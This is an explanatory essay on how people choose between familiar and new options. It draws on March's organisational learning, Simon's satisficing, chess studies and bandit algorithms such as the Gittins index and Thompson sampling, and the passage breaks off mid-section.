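# Exploration and Exploitation under Bounded Rationality: How People Choose between New and Familiar Options

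## The choice between a familiar option and a new one

The exploration–exploitation dilemma is the problem of how often to repeat a choice that has worked and how often to try something less familiar. It arises whenever a person chooses repeatedly and learns about an option mainly by taking it. For example, a diner can return to a favourite restaurant or try a new one, and a doctor can prescribe a drug that usually helps or try another. Trying something new risks a worse result now but may reveal a better option for later. Psychologists, economists, biologists and computer scientists study the problem. Much of the evidence on how skilled people handle it comes from board games, because a chess player can repeat a familiar opening or depart from it at any move.

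Gukesh Dommaraju of India, the world chess champion, chose a familiar option and then a new one within five days in November 2026, during his title match in Geneva against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan. In the first game, playing Black, he chose the Berlin Defence, an opening with a long history of safe draws. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) reports that Vladimir Kramnik used it four times against Garry Kasparov in the 2000 championship match, drew all four games and won the title. Gukesh also drew, but ChessBase's *World Championship Game 1* (2026) describes him having to defend precisely while short of time. In the fourth game, playing White, he moved his queen to b1 on his ninth move, which nobody had done in that position before, according to the news agency IANS's *World Chess Championship* (2026). ChessBase's *World Championship Game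 4* (2026) noted that Sindarov answered accurately, and the game was drawn.

Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on present knowledge. Exploration means choosing an option that looks worse or is less known, and giving up some immediate reward, in order to learn about it. The Berlin in the first game fits exploitation well enough. The queen move is harder to classify. Gukesh told the press that it "would be dubious without preparation", which suggests that he had studied it at home. But in its match report, *WCC 2026 Round 4* (2026), the free chess site Lichess inferred from his use of the clock that he was already out of his specific preparation. If he had studied the move beforehand and judged it his best, then playing it was exploitation, however new and strange it looked to everyone else, and he had done the exploring earlier, at home.

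Gukesh could not have worked out the truth about either choice, and this subject assumes that people cannot do so. Bounded rationality, an idea from the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, means choosing sensibly with limited information, time and ability to calculate. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) named three ways in which people fall short of omniscience: they do not know all their alternatives, they are uncertain about outside events, and they cannot calculate the consequences of what they do. His best-known remedy, satisficing, is to search through options and take the first that is good enough. Chess removes most of the first two difficulties, because the rules fix which moves are legal and there are no dice or hidden cards. The opponent's intentions stay hidden, but most of the remaining difficulty is calculation.

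### March's argument

James March, who studied organisations at Stanford, popularised the terms "exploration" and "exploitation". In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), he contrasted "the exploration of new possibilities" with "the exploitation of old certainties", and credited the underlying concern to earlier writers, including the economist Joseph Schumpeter and the computer scientist John Holland. The paper inspired so much research across so many fields that it needed its own structured review, *Revisiting James March (1991)* (2018).

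March used the words broadly. He counted search, variation, play, discovery and risk taking as exploration, but risk taking does not always belong with the rest. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) reported that Gukesh, two points behind in the ninth game in Geneva, chose the Modern Defence to create winning chances with Black. That is exploration by March's list, but under the narrower definition above it counts only if he also hoped to learn something he could use later, and he had just five games left. The number of choices still to come is called the horizon, and a short one leaves little time to use what one learns.

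March's central argument is that an organisation that learns from experience will learn to exploit, because the rewards of exploitation come sooner and are clearer. An organisation needs both exploitation and exploration, and they compete for the same money and attention. People who exploit can soon see that their work succeeded, while the returns to exploration are less certain, take longer to arrive, and often go to some other part of the organisation. Practice then adds to the advantage of exploitation, because it raises skill, which raises the reward and makes the activity more likely next time. March concluded that competence in an inferior activity can grow until it shuts out a superior one in which the organisation has little experience.

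A chess player can fall into the same trap. Suppose she scores 55 per cent with her old defence, and would score 60 per cent with a different one after playing it twenty times, but only 45 per cent until then. During those twenty games the old defence will look better, so she will give up the new one for what seems a good reason. March also saw the opposite failure, in which people who only explore suffer the drawbacks of experimenting but never become good enough at anything to benefit.

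March supported the argument with a simulation. Reality consists of 30 yes-or-no facts. Fifty members of an organisation hold beliefs about them, some right, some wrong, some blank, and the organisation keeps an official code of beliefs that starts out blank. In each period, members who differ from the code adopt its belief with some fixed probability, while the code shifts towards the majority view of those members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. Eventually everyone agrees, rightly or wrongly, and learning stops. March found that the final level of knowledge was higher when members adopted the code slowly, because quick learners gave up their own correct beliefs before these could enter the code. When members did learn quickly, a moderate turnover of staff improved the code. Recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they knew different things.

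March's model shows how such a process could work, but he chose its rules and numbers and did not measure any firm. The model's members learn only from one another and never test a belief against reality, whereas a chess player gets a result after every game. Still, chess has something close to March's code in its published opening moves, which players learn from and which change when someone does better by departing from them.

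### Lines, theory and the game tree

A line is a particular sequence of moves from the start of a chess game. Opening theory is the published and memorised body of lines for the first phase of play. At a high level, theory covers many moves. *World Cup Round 4 Game 1* (2025), a report by FIDE, the international chess federation, describes Aleksey Grebnev and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave rapidly playing their first sixteen moves along a line that correspondence players, who rely heavily on computer analysis, had explored in depth. Professionals spend months preparing such lines before a title match, knowing that they will never play most of them.

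In chess, a novelty is a move that does not appear in any earlier game in the record being used. Magnus Carlsen played one in the fourth game of his 2021 title defence against Ian Nepomniachtchi. *Nepo Holds Carlsen With Petroff In Game 4 FIDE World Chess Championship* recounts that after fifteen moves the two were still repeating a game from 2017. On his eighteenth move Carlsen put a knight on h4, a move that the leading grandmaster Fabiano Caruana said he had not known. The opening was the Petroff, which Sindarov also chose in the fourth game in Geneva. Before 2021 it had appeared in fourteen championship games, eleven of them draws.

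The game tree is a diagram of all possible move sequences. Its root is the starting position, each branch is a legal move, and each point represents one sequence. Different sequences can lead to the same position on the board but are separate points in the tree, so a new sequence may lead to a position that has been reached before.

Engines, which are programs that play or evaluate board games, are now far better than any person at chess and Go. A rating summarises a player's past results as a number. The usual formula gives a player rated d points above their opponent an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. Grebnev was rated 2611 and Vachier-Lagrave 2737, a gap of 126, so the formula predicts about 0.67 points a game for Vachier-Lagrave.

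In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 361 points, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Like chess, Go has well-studied opening sequences that professional players memorise.

### New to whom

People call a move new in three senses, and the fourth game in Geneva contains an example of each.

A move can be new to the person who plays it. Sindarov had seldom used the Petroff, although IANS reported that he knew it from playing against it. His choice surprised many experts, but the opening was not new to chess. This kind of novelty matters most for exploration by an individual, because what a player can learn depends on what that player has not yet tried.

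A move can also be new to the opponent. On his fifth move, Gukesh put a bishop on e2, which others had done only very rarely, and Sindarov spent 18 minutes on his reply. That was 15 per cent of the two hours each player had for the first forty moves. A player can seek this effect without wanting to learn anything.

The queen move to b1 was new to the whole record of games. This kind of newness is the easiest to count, but the count depends on which games the record includes. Perotti, Jo and colleagues (2013), in *Innovation and nested preferential growth in chess playing behavior*, built a game tree from about 1.4 million games played between 1998 and 2007, adding them in order of date. They counted an innovation at the point where a game first left the tree built from earlier games, so each game could have at most one. The tree was empty at the start of 1998, so the first games added counted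 as innovations even where they followed lines a century old. To see how much this late start mattered, Perotti and colleagues generated ten million artificial games, analysed only the last million, and found no significant difference in the overall pattern. Even so, any single innovation in their data may have been played before. ChessBase, which sells chess software, now offers more than 8 million games online, and some moves that look new in the smaller collection will have a precedent there.

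### Why board games serve as evidence

Most real choices between familiar and new options are poorly recorded. Nobody has a complete list of the restaurants a diner considered and rejected, for example. Tournament chess players, however, write down every move, and large databases preserve their games, so researchers can see what a player chose, what that player had chosen before, and what everyone else had played in the same position. Players also have real money at stake, with each win in Geneva worth $200,000 from a prize fund of $2.5 million.

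An engine measures the quality of a move by looking many moves ahead and scoring the position. The difference between the scores for its preferred move and the move actually played estimates how much worse the played move was. However, this estimate assumes a strong reply and leaves out the 18 minutes that a surprising move takes from an opponent's clock, so a move with a slightly lower score may still have been a good choice against a human.

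The other attraction is the number of possible games. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated this number for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), and Hsu (2013) sets out the arithmetic in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black can be played in roughly 30 × 30, or about 1,000, ways. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves, and 1,000 multiplied by itself 40 times is 10^120. A machine that examined a billion billion sequences every second for ten billion years would get through fewer than 10^36 of them. This comparison overstates the work needed to solve chess, because many sequences reach the same position and a clever search can skip whole branches. But nobody has come near solving chess from its first move, and Go has even more possible games.

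The records' one serious gap is that they contain moves but not the reasons for them. In a database, a novelty tried as an experiment looks identical to one that its player had analysed for a month.

### The puzzle

Maschler, Solan and Zamir prove in their textbook *Game Theory* that in chess either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw, a result they credit to the mathematician John von Neumann. One way to see why is to work backwards from the final positions, labelling each a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Each earlier position then gets the best label that the player to move can reach. Since the rules do not let a game run forever, the labels eventually reach the starting position. Computers have done this for endings with only a few pieces left, but nobody knows which label is correct for the full game.

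A perfect calculator would know the value of every move, so a trial could teach it nothing. It might vary its play among moves of equal value, but it would have no reason to accept a worse result now for the sake of information. It would therefore face no dilemma between familiar and new moves. In *The game of chess*, Simon and Schaeffer (1992) drew the related conclusion that the only interesting theory of chess is one of how a player with limited knowledge and computing power finds good moves.

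New moves in actual games must therefore have another explanation. A player may not know how good the familiar line or the new one is, or may know both well but be unable to calculate far enough to compare them. A player may also choose a new move they think is no better than the old one to make the opponent calculate, which works only because the opponent's ability to calculate is limited too. Gukesh's bishop move fits the last explanation best, given its effect on Sindarov's clock, but the moves alone are not enough to rule out the others.

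## Simon: searching until an option is good enough

Herbert Simon set out his alternative to perfect calculation in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists at the time usually described a person who knows the relevant options, has stable preferences, and can compute which option ranks highest. Simon wanted a theory that real people could follow. He first used the phrase "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024), but the idea is already in the 1955 paper.

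### The parts of a choice

Simon began with the elements that most theories of choice share. A person has a set of options and considers only some of them. Each option can lead to one or more outcomes, and each outcome has a payoff, a number for how much the person values it. The person may also know how probable each outcome is. In chess, for example, White has twenty legal first moves, but a player may seriously consider only two. The outcomes are a win, a draw and a loss, with payoffs of 1, ½ and 0.

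He then listed three standard rules for choosing:

- The max-min rule assumes that the worst possible outcome of each option will happen, and picks the option whose worst outcome is best.
- The probabilistic rule multiplies each payoff by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the highest total.
- The certainty rule applies when each option has exactly one known outcome, and picks the option with the best one.

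The rules can lead to different choices. Suppose one opening draws 80 per cent of the time and wins the rest, while another wins 65 per cent and loses the rest. A player using the max-min rule chooses the first, because its worst result is a draw. A player using the probabilistic rule chooses the second, because it averages 0.65 points and the first averages 0.60. The certainty rule doesn't apply, because neither opening has a single known result.

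All three rules require the person to foresee every possible outcome and rank all the payoffs consistently. The probabilistic rule also requires a probability for each outcome. Simon wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in complex situations. He also had little evidence for his own alternative, which he based on everyday observation, and he admitted that the unconscious mind might be better at deciding than the conscious one.

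### Search, test and stop

Simon's main simplification was to allow only two payoffs, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. The aspiration level, a term from psychology, is the dividing line between them. A person first decides which outcomes would be satisfactory, then searches for an option that can lead only to those. If she examines options one at a time, she takes the first satisfactory one. She doesn't need to know what every option leads to. Once she has found a satisfactory option, more information cannot improve her choice, because no payoff is higher than 1.

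One objection is that people care about the difference between good and very good. A seller who would accept $15,000 for a house would still rather get $25,000 than $16,000. Simon answered that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or reject $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will offer $25,000. He added that extra money may matter less and less above some price, which would make two payoffs, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, a fair approximation. The first answer is more convincing, since few sellers are indifferent to another $9,000.

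The method also works for people who have several goals they cannot measure on a single scale. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige. She can set an aspiration level for each and take the first job that meets them all, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

Simon thought that chess players choose many of their moves this way after the opening. The player has in mind some positions, perhaps ten moves ahead, that are clearly won. She picks a move that reaches one of them if her opponent cooperates, and then checks the opponent's other replies. If a reply spoils the plan, she drops the move and tries another. She only needs to notice when a position changes from won to drawn or lost, so she does not have to score positions finely.

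Simon tried this procedure on two middlegame chess positions. Eight moves by each player produce about 10^24 legal continuations, which agrees with Shannon's estimate of 1,000 for each pair of moves. Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 in each position. That count is one person's rough estimate, and he did not report how good the resulting moves were.

If several options are good enough, the choice depends on which one the person examines first, and Simon said that he had no theory to predict that order. He gave the example of a chess player who finds a forced checkmate and plays it without checking whether another move also forces one. The order matters a good deal in the opening, because a player will probably think of her usual moves first and, if they are good enough, may never consider anything else.

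### When search goes well or badly

A person may find no satisfactory option, or so many that the aspiration level hardly narrows the choice. Simon suggested that people adjust in two ways over a series of choices. They can raise their aspiration level when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find. They can also consider fewer options when search is easy and more when it is hard. He thought that more persistent people rely more on the second adjustment.

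The second adjustment amounts to a theory of when people explore. The player in the earlier example scores 55 per cent with her old defence and could score 60 per cent with another after twenty games of practice. If she is content with 50 per cent, she has no reason to look at other defences. If she wants 58 per cent, the old defence is not good enough, and she must either lower her aspirations or consider alternatives. If the theory is right, people try new things mostly after disappointing results, and they do so out of dissatisfaction rather than to learn something.

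Even if she widens her search, she may not switch to the better defence. If she holds it to the same 58 per cent standard from the start, she will drop it too early, which is the trap March described.

Simon had some informal evidence that people add to the options they are given. He gave students and friends a business problem in which the payoff depended heavily on an uncertain event. One option could lead to either a very large profit or ruin, and nobody could compute the relevant probability. People tried to invent new options that depended less on the event, rather than choosing from those in the problem.

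### Selling a house

In an appendix, Simon worked out how a perfectly informed seller would set an aspiration level. Each day the seller of a house sets an acceptance price and sells if an offer exceeds it. The best acceptance price for today equals the price she can expect to get if she does not sell today and acts optimally from tomorrow.

Suppose she gets one offer a day, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and must take whatever comes on the last day. The last offer is worth 50 on average, so on the day before, she should accept anything above 50.

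With two days left after today, she should accept an offer only if it is at least what she can expect to get by waiting. Half the time, tomorrow's offer will be above 50 and she will take it, getting 75 on average. The other half of the time, she will reject it and expect 50 on the last day. The average of 75 and 50 is 62.5, so that is today's acceptance price.

The same reasoning works for any number of days. If tomorrow's acceptance price is p, tomorrow's offer beats it with probability (100 − p)/100 and is then worth (100 + p)/2 on average. Otherwise she rejects the offer and can expect to get p on average from the remaining days. Today's acceptance price is therefore (10,000 + p²)/200. This gives 69.5 with three days left after today, 74.2 with four, and about 86 with ten, so she should be choosier when she has more days left.

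She can do this only if she knows how likely each offer is on every remaining day. Simon's more realistic seller does not know this and never calculates a probability. She settles on a price at which she is sure she could sell by some later date, and starts with a high acceptance price. As offers come in, she gradually lowers or raises this acceptance price until she accepts one.

A seller who satisfices may not lose much. With five days of offers, a seller who calculates perfectly gets 77.5 on average, while one who holds out for 70 until the last day and then takes what comes gets 76.6. But the level has to be reasonable. Holding out for 90 brings only 65.5 on average, and accepting anything above 40 brings 69.5. Satisficing can come close to the best possible result when experience has taught people roughly what to aim for.

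### Is satisficing just optimising with search costs?

The house example suggests an objection that Giarlotta and Petralia attribute to the economist George Stigler. Searching and calculating take time and effort, so a person who stops at a good enough option may be maximising after all, if looking further would take more time and effort than the likely gain is worth. On this view, the aspiration level is the best point at which to stop searching. Stigler analysed the purchase of a used car in this way in 1961.

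Simon answered in his Nobel lecture that adding search costs makes the problem harder, because a person would then have to estimate the costs and benefits of further search in a situation that was already too complicated to calculate. He conceded that if people keep adjusting their aspirations for long enough, their choices might match those of an optimiser who takes search costs into account. His claim was about how people reach their choices, and he thought they could do it with little calculation and very incomplete information.

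Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than sixty years of research and argued that the two sides had mostly studied different situations. When a person knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, and can do the calculation, optimising is the standard and satisficing usually falls short of it. When nobody can identify the best option, satisficing can do better than more complex methods. The house with known odds is an example of the first situation, and Artinger and colleagues placed chess and Go in the second.

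This division helps us work out what people should do, but not what they actually do. It is hard to tell from behaviour whether someone is optimising or satisficing, because an optimiser may also stop at a fixed level. Suppose the house seller has no deadline but pays 2 for each new offer. If she already has an offer of r, waiting for one more gains her (100 − r)²/200 on average, which equals 2 when r is 80. She should therefore stop at the first offer above 80, and a satisficer who happened to want 80 would behave the same way. To tell them apart, researchers need a case where the two theories predict different behaviour.

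### A laboratory test

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, asked New York University students to choose among amounts of money that were tedious to work out. Each option was a string of additions and subtractions written out in words, and students received the value of the option they chose. Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option had three or seven operations. In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent of the time when they had 40 options with seven operations each.

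In a second experiment, 76 students could change their selection at any time within two minutes. The computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards. It therefore made sense to keep the best option found so far selected at all times, so the researchers could follow each search by recording the selections.

Most students searched as Simon had described. They usually switched from a lower amount to a higher one, which suggests that they evaluated options one by one. For each type of list, Caplin and colleagues then estimated the amount above which students stopped searching. A rule of stopping above that amount and otherwise continuing matched about 86 per cent of decisions when the options were simple and 78 per cent when they were complicated, compared with 50 per cent for random stopping. A rule of searching for a fixed time did not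 fit, because students who found a high amount early stopped early.

Some results suggest that the students were not optimising. If each option costs the same effort to examine, the best stopping level does not depend on how many options there are. But the students' level for simple options rose from $9.54 with ten options to $15.54 with forty. In the second experiment, the best level also fell over time, because later changes were less likely to affect payment, but Caplin and colleagues found no such fall in the students' levels. They suggested that students were using a rule of thumb that works fairly well in many situations. However, students set lower levels when the options were harder to work out, as someone weighing search costs would.

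The order of search, for which Simon had no theory, also mattered. About half of the students in the second experiment tended to work down the screen from the top, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom.

Other evidence is more mixed. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose between products. People were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and their rule for when to stop looking combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

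### Millions of chess endgames

Chess endgames allow a test with far more data, because computers have solved almost every position with six or fewer pieces. Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, collected all rated games between people on Lichess from January 2013 to August 2020. They selected solved positions where the player had at least one winning move and at least one move that gave up the win. To limit the sample to experienced players, they left out each player's first thousand endgame moves from winning positions. This left about 227 million decisions by about 237,000 players.

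On average, 15.5 of the 20.6 legal moves were winning, and players chose a non-winning move about 6 per cent of the time. A satisficer who judged every move correctly would never make such a mistake, because there was always a winning move. Salant and Spenkuch therefore assumed that players misjudge moves, especially complex ones. They measured a move's complexity by how many moves it would take to reach checkmate with best play, and by how many replies the opponent would have.

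The two theories make different predictions when options differ in complexity. Suppose a position has ten winning moves, each truly worth 10 to the player. Nine are simple, so the player's estimate of each falls between 9 and 11. The tenth is complex, so the player's estimate could fall between 4 and 16.

A maximiser picks the move with the highest estimate. Five times in twelve, the complex move's estimate is above 11 and beats all the others, so the maximiser plays it about 43 per cent of the time. If it were as simple as the rest, she would play it 10 per cent of the time.

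A satisficer with an aspiration level of 8 examines moves in random order and takes the first that seems worth at least 8. The simple moves always pass, but the complex one fails a third of the time, so she plays it only about 7 per cent of the time. Making one winning move more complex should lead maximisers to choose the other winning moves less often and satisficers to choose them more often.

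The Lichess players behaved like satisficers. When one winning move was more complex, they chose the other winning moves more often. This held in slower games and in positions with ten or fewer legal moves, where comparing every move should be easiest. Salant and Spenkuch tested each of the 61,337 players with at least a thousand decisions, and rejected maximising for more than 80 per cent of them.

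The simplest wins are often the shortest, but a preference for quick wins does not seem to explain the players' choices. The researchers compared moves that were equally far from checkmate but left the opponent with different numbers of replies. Moves with more replies tended to lead to slightly faster wins, because the opponent had more chances to go wrong, yet players chose them less often.

Salant and Spenkuch also tested whether complex moves are harder to judge. In an online experiment, 3,966 chess players looked at endgame positions with one move highlighted and had to say whether it was winning, drawing or losing. They made more errors when checkmate was further away and, to a smaller extent, when the opponent had more replies. Raw game data in an earlier version of the study, *Complexity and Choice* (2021), fit this result. Players gave up a winning position about 3 per cent of the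 time when they could force checkmate within fifteen moves, counting both sides' moves, but more than 20 per cent of the time when the shortest win took over sixty.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, players lose nothing by satisficing in these positions, because every winning move is equally good. The payoffs take only a few values, as in Simon's simplified model, whereas one opening can be slightly better or worse than another. Second, most of these games were fast, and half of the decisions took a second or less.

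The second is that the test rules out only maximisers who pick the highest estimate without marking it down for uncertainty. A cautious player who compared all her options might still avoid a complex winning move, because she lowers her opinion of moves that lead to complications. So the evidence is strong that players do not simply choose the move with the highest estimate, but weaker that they stop at the first one that is good enough.

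### Learning by choosing

The students and the endgame players could evaluate an option by thinking about it. A player considering a new opening can do some of this at home, but she can learn part of its value to her only by playing it. Simon pointed out in 1955 that nobody knows how much they like cheese until they have eaten some, and that people may choose an option to find out what it leads to. The information they gain is then part of the option's payoff, so an option that falls short of the aspiration level may still be worth choosing.

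Simon did not build this into his model, but he suggested splitting each payoff into two parts, the immediate result and the position it leaves the person in for later choices. The player with the two defences shows why the second part matters. In her first twenty games with the new defence she scores 45 per cent, which is two points fewer than she would have scored with her old one. After that she gains a twentieth of a point per game, so she needs forty more games to make up the loss. If she expects to use the defence in more than sixty games, she should switch. With an aspiration level of 50 per cent, she would keep the old defence even if she had a thousand games to play.

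## What a trial of an uncertain option is worth

The player with two defences knew that the new one would score 60 per cent after twenty games. A real player has to guess, and she improves her guess by playing. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a bandit problem, after the slot machines nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines, each with its own payout rate. She doesn't know the rates and sees only what her chosen machine pays. She wants to win as much as possible before her turns run out.

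*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the problem to the Yale biostatistician William Thompson, who argued in 1933 that results from early patients, however few, should guide the treatment of later ones. The problem proved very hard, and the mathematician Peter Whittle recalled that Allied analysts spent so much energy on it during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as sabotage.

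### One small case

Suppose a player has a familiar defence that wins 60 per cent of the time, and ignore draws. She knows nothing about a new defence, so she treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which gives an expected rate of 50 per cent. She wants to win as many of her remaining games as possible.

She also needs a way to learn from results. If every win rate was equally likely at the start, then after s wins and f losses her chance of winning the next game with the new defence is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). One win raises it from 1/2 to 2/3, because a good defence is more likely than a bad one to have produced the win. One loss lowers it to 1/3. Two wins raise it to 3/4, and one win and one loss return it to 1/2.

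The solution starts from the last game and works backwards.

With one game left, she expects 0.6 wins from the familiar defence and 0.5 from the new one, so she plays the familiar one.

With two games left, if she tries the new defence first, she expects 0.5 wins from that game. If she wins, she keeps the new defence and expects 0.667 wins from the last game. If she loses, she goes back to the familiar one and expects 0.6. The total is 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.133 wins, less than the 1.2 she expects from playing the familiar defence in both games.

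With three games left, if she tries the new defence and loses the first game, she goes back to the familiar defence for the other two, which are worth 1.2. If she wins, she plays the new defence again, with a 2/3 chance of success. If she wins again, she expects 0.75 from the last game, and if she loses, she returns to the familiar defence for 0.6. After a first win, the last two games are therefore worth 0.667 + ⅔ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 0.6 = 1.367. Trying the new defence first is worth 0.5 + ½ × 1.367 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.783. Staying with the familiar defence is worth 1.8, so she should stay, but the difference is only 0.017.

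With four games left, a loss in the first leaves three games with the familiar defence, worth 1.8. After a win, she again has a 2/3 chance in the second game. If she wins again, her chance rises to 3/4 and the last two games are worth 0.75 + ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.6 = 1.5. If she loses, she goes back to the familiar defence for 1.2. The three games after a first win are therefore worth 0.667 + ⅔ × 1.5 + ⅓ × 1.2 = 2.067. Trying the new defence first is worth 0.5 + ½ × 2.067 + ½ × 1.8 = 2.433, compared with 2.4 for staying with the familiar one, so she should now try it.

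| Games left | Familiar defence throughout | New defence first, then the best choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 | −0.067 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 | −0.017 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 | +0.033 |
| 5 | 3.000 | 3.087 | +0.087 |

The rows differ only in how many games are left. She knows the same amount about the two defences in each. The first trial always loses her 0.1 wins on average. With three games left, a win in the trial raises her expected wins from the other two games by 0.167. She wins the trial half the time, so the information is worth 0.083 wins. With four games left it is worth 0.133, more than the 0.1 she loses by trying.

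The information has value only because she is unsure. If she knew that the new defence won exactly 50 per cent of the time, she should never play it, however many games she had left. Because she doesn't know, she can keep the new defence if it does well and drop it if it does badly.

### Why exact answers grow out of reach

The example is easy because only one option is uncertain. If both are, the player has to plan for every combination of wins and losses the two might produce. With two uncertain options and 100 choices there are about 4.4 million possible records of past results, with three options about 1.6 billion, and with ten more than 10^22. The number grows roughly as the horizon raised to twice the number of options, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

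Computers can find the best choices in larger problems than many researchers assumed. Jacko's program found and stored the best choice for every possible record with two options and up to 1,440 choices, on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. But most real problems are much larger, and nobody could do the calculation in their head. In *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021) concluded that people must rely on approximations.

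### The Gittins index

In the 1970s the mathematician John Gittins found that, under certain conditions, a person can evaluate each option separately and still choose optimally. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) summarises the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

The player can find the index of the new defence by comparing it with a defence that wins at a known rate. If that were her only alternative, she should try the new defence when the known rate is 10 per cent but not when it is 95 per cent. The Gittins index is the rate in between at which the two choices are equally good. Once she has the index of every option, she picks the highest. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, computes the index by guessing a rate, working backwards much as in the example above, and raising the guess if the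 uncertain option is better or lowering it if it is worse.

The theory replaces a fixed number of games with a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, each game counts 90 per cent as much as the one before. This is equivalent to a 10 per cent chance that each game is her last, so she would play ten games on average.

For that factor, a table in Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* gives an index of 0.70 to an option whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. So she should try such a defence, which she expects to win with half the time, even if her familiar one wins 69 per cent of its games. The index falls to 0.50 after one loss and rises to 0.80 after one win. After one of each it is 0.63, so a player whose familiar defence wins 60 per cent should carry on with the new one, whereas the player with four games left went back to her familiar one.

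Weber's table also shows how the index favours options with short records. A defence with one win and two losses has an index of 0.5163, and one with five wins and six losses has an index of 0.5156. The player should choose the first, even though its expected success rate is 40 per cent and the second's is 46 per cent, because its short record leaves more chance that it is much better than expected.

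Gittins's result requires several conditions:

- The options are independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about the others.
- Only the chosen option can change.
- The person chooses one option at a time.
- The discount factor stays the same, and there is no fixed last game.

The theory allows options to improve with use, so it covers the player from the previous section, whose new defence needs twenty games of practice. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new defence has an index of 47 per cent, so she should keep the old one, which scores 55 per cent. With a factor of 0.99, which corresponds to playing a hundred games on average, the index is 57 per cent and she should switch.

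The other conditions are harder to meet in chess. Two related openings can lead to similar positions, so learning about one teaches her about the other. An opening can also get worse while she isn't playing it, if someone else finds a good reply, and a title match ends after a limited number of games.

### Cheaper rules

Several simpler rules give up perfection in return for far less work.

The upper confidence bound rule adds a bonus to the average result of each option, and the bonus is larger for options with fewer trials. In the version that Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, presents, the player tries every option once and then picks the one with the highest value of

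average result + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of choices so far, n is the number of times she has tried this option, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that after fifty games she has won 60 per cent of forty games with the old defence and 45 per cent of ten with the new one. The old defence gets 0.60 + 0.44 = 1.04 and the new one gets 0.45 + 0.88 = 1.33, so she plays the new one again.

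Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved a limit on how much this rule can lose on average, compared with always choosing the best option. With K options, n choices in all and a gap of Δ between the best two, the limit is 8K ln n/Δ + 5K. This is a strong result for a website that makes millions of choices, but it doesn't help a chess player choosing between two defences over a thousand games. If their win rates differ by five percentage points, the limit is about 2,200 wins, while playing the worse defence every time would lose her only 50. The limit doesn't fall below the loss from always playing the worse defence until she has played about 70,000 games. The rule may do much better than its limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

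Under Thompson's own rule, now called Thompson sampling, the player draws a plausible success rate for each option from her current beliefs, picks the option with the highest draw, and updates her beliefs after the game. In the small example, her draw for the familiar defence is always 0.6, and her draw for the new one is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, so she has a 40 per cent chance of trying the new one. That chance rises to 64 per cent after one win with the new defence, or falls to 16 per cent after one loss. Thompson proposed the rule in 1933, but nobody proved a limit of this kind for it until 2012, according to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012).

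Epsilon-greedy is the simplest strategy. The player picks at random with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise picks the option with the best average so far. If epsilon is 10 per cent and she has two options, she plays the one that looks worse in 5 per cent of her games.

The upper confidence bound rule produces directed exploration, which means choosing an option because less is known about it. Epsilon-greedy produces random exploration, in which choices vary without favouring the less known option. Thompson sampling is also random but tends to try uncertain options more. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example with three options, the second of which has almost no chance of being the best. Thompson sampling picks them about 82, 0 and 18 per cent of the time, while epsilon-greedy would try the second as often as the third.

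| Rule | What the player must remember | What she must work out before each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | Wins and losses with every option, and games left | The best choice for every record that could still arise |
| Gittins index | Wins and losses with every option | One index for each option, which she can look up in a table |
| Upper confidence bound | Average and number of trials for every option | One short formula for each option |
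| Thompson sampling | Wins and losses with every option | One random draw for each option |
| Epsilon-greedy | Average and number of trials for every option | Which average is highest, and a random draw |

The last three rules, in these basic forms, ignore how many games are left. In the final game, Thompson sampling would still pick the new defence 40 per cent of the time, although she can no longer use what she learns. People do take this into account, at least in the laboratory. Feng and colleagues found that people explored more, in both ways, when more choices remained.

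### Thinking instead of trying

A slot machine's payouts depend on chance, so a gambler can learn how often it pays only by seeing more plays, not by thinking about it. In chess, the rules already determine whether a position is won, drawn or lost, and a player is unsure only because she can't finish the calculation.

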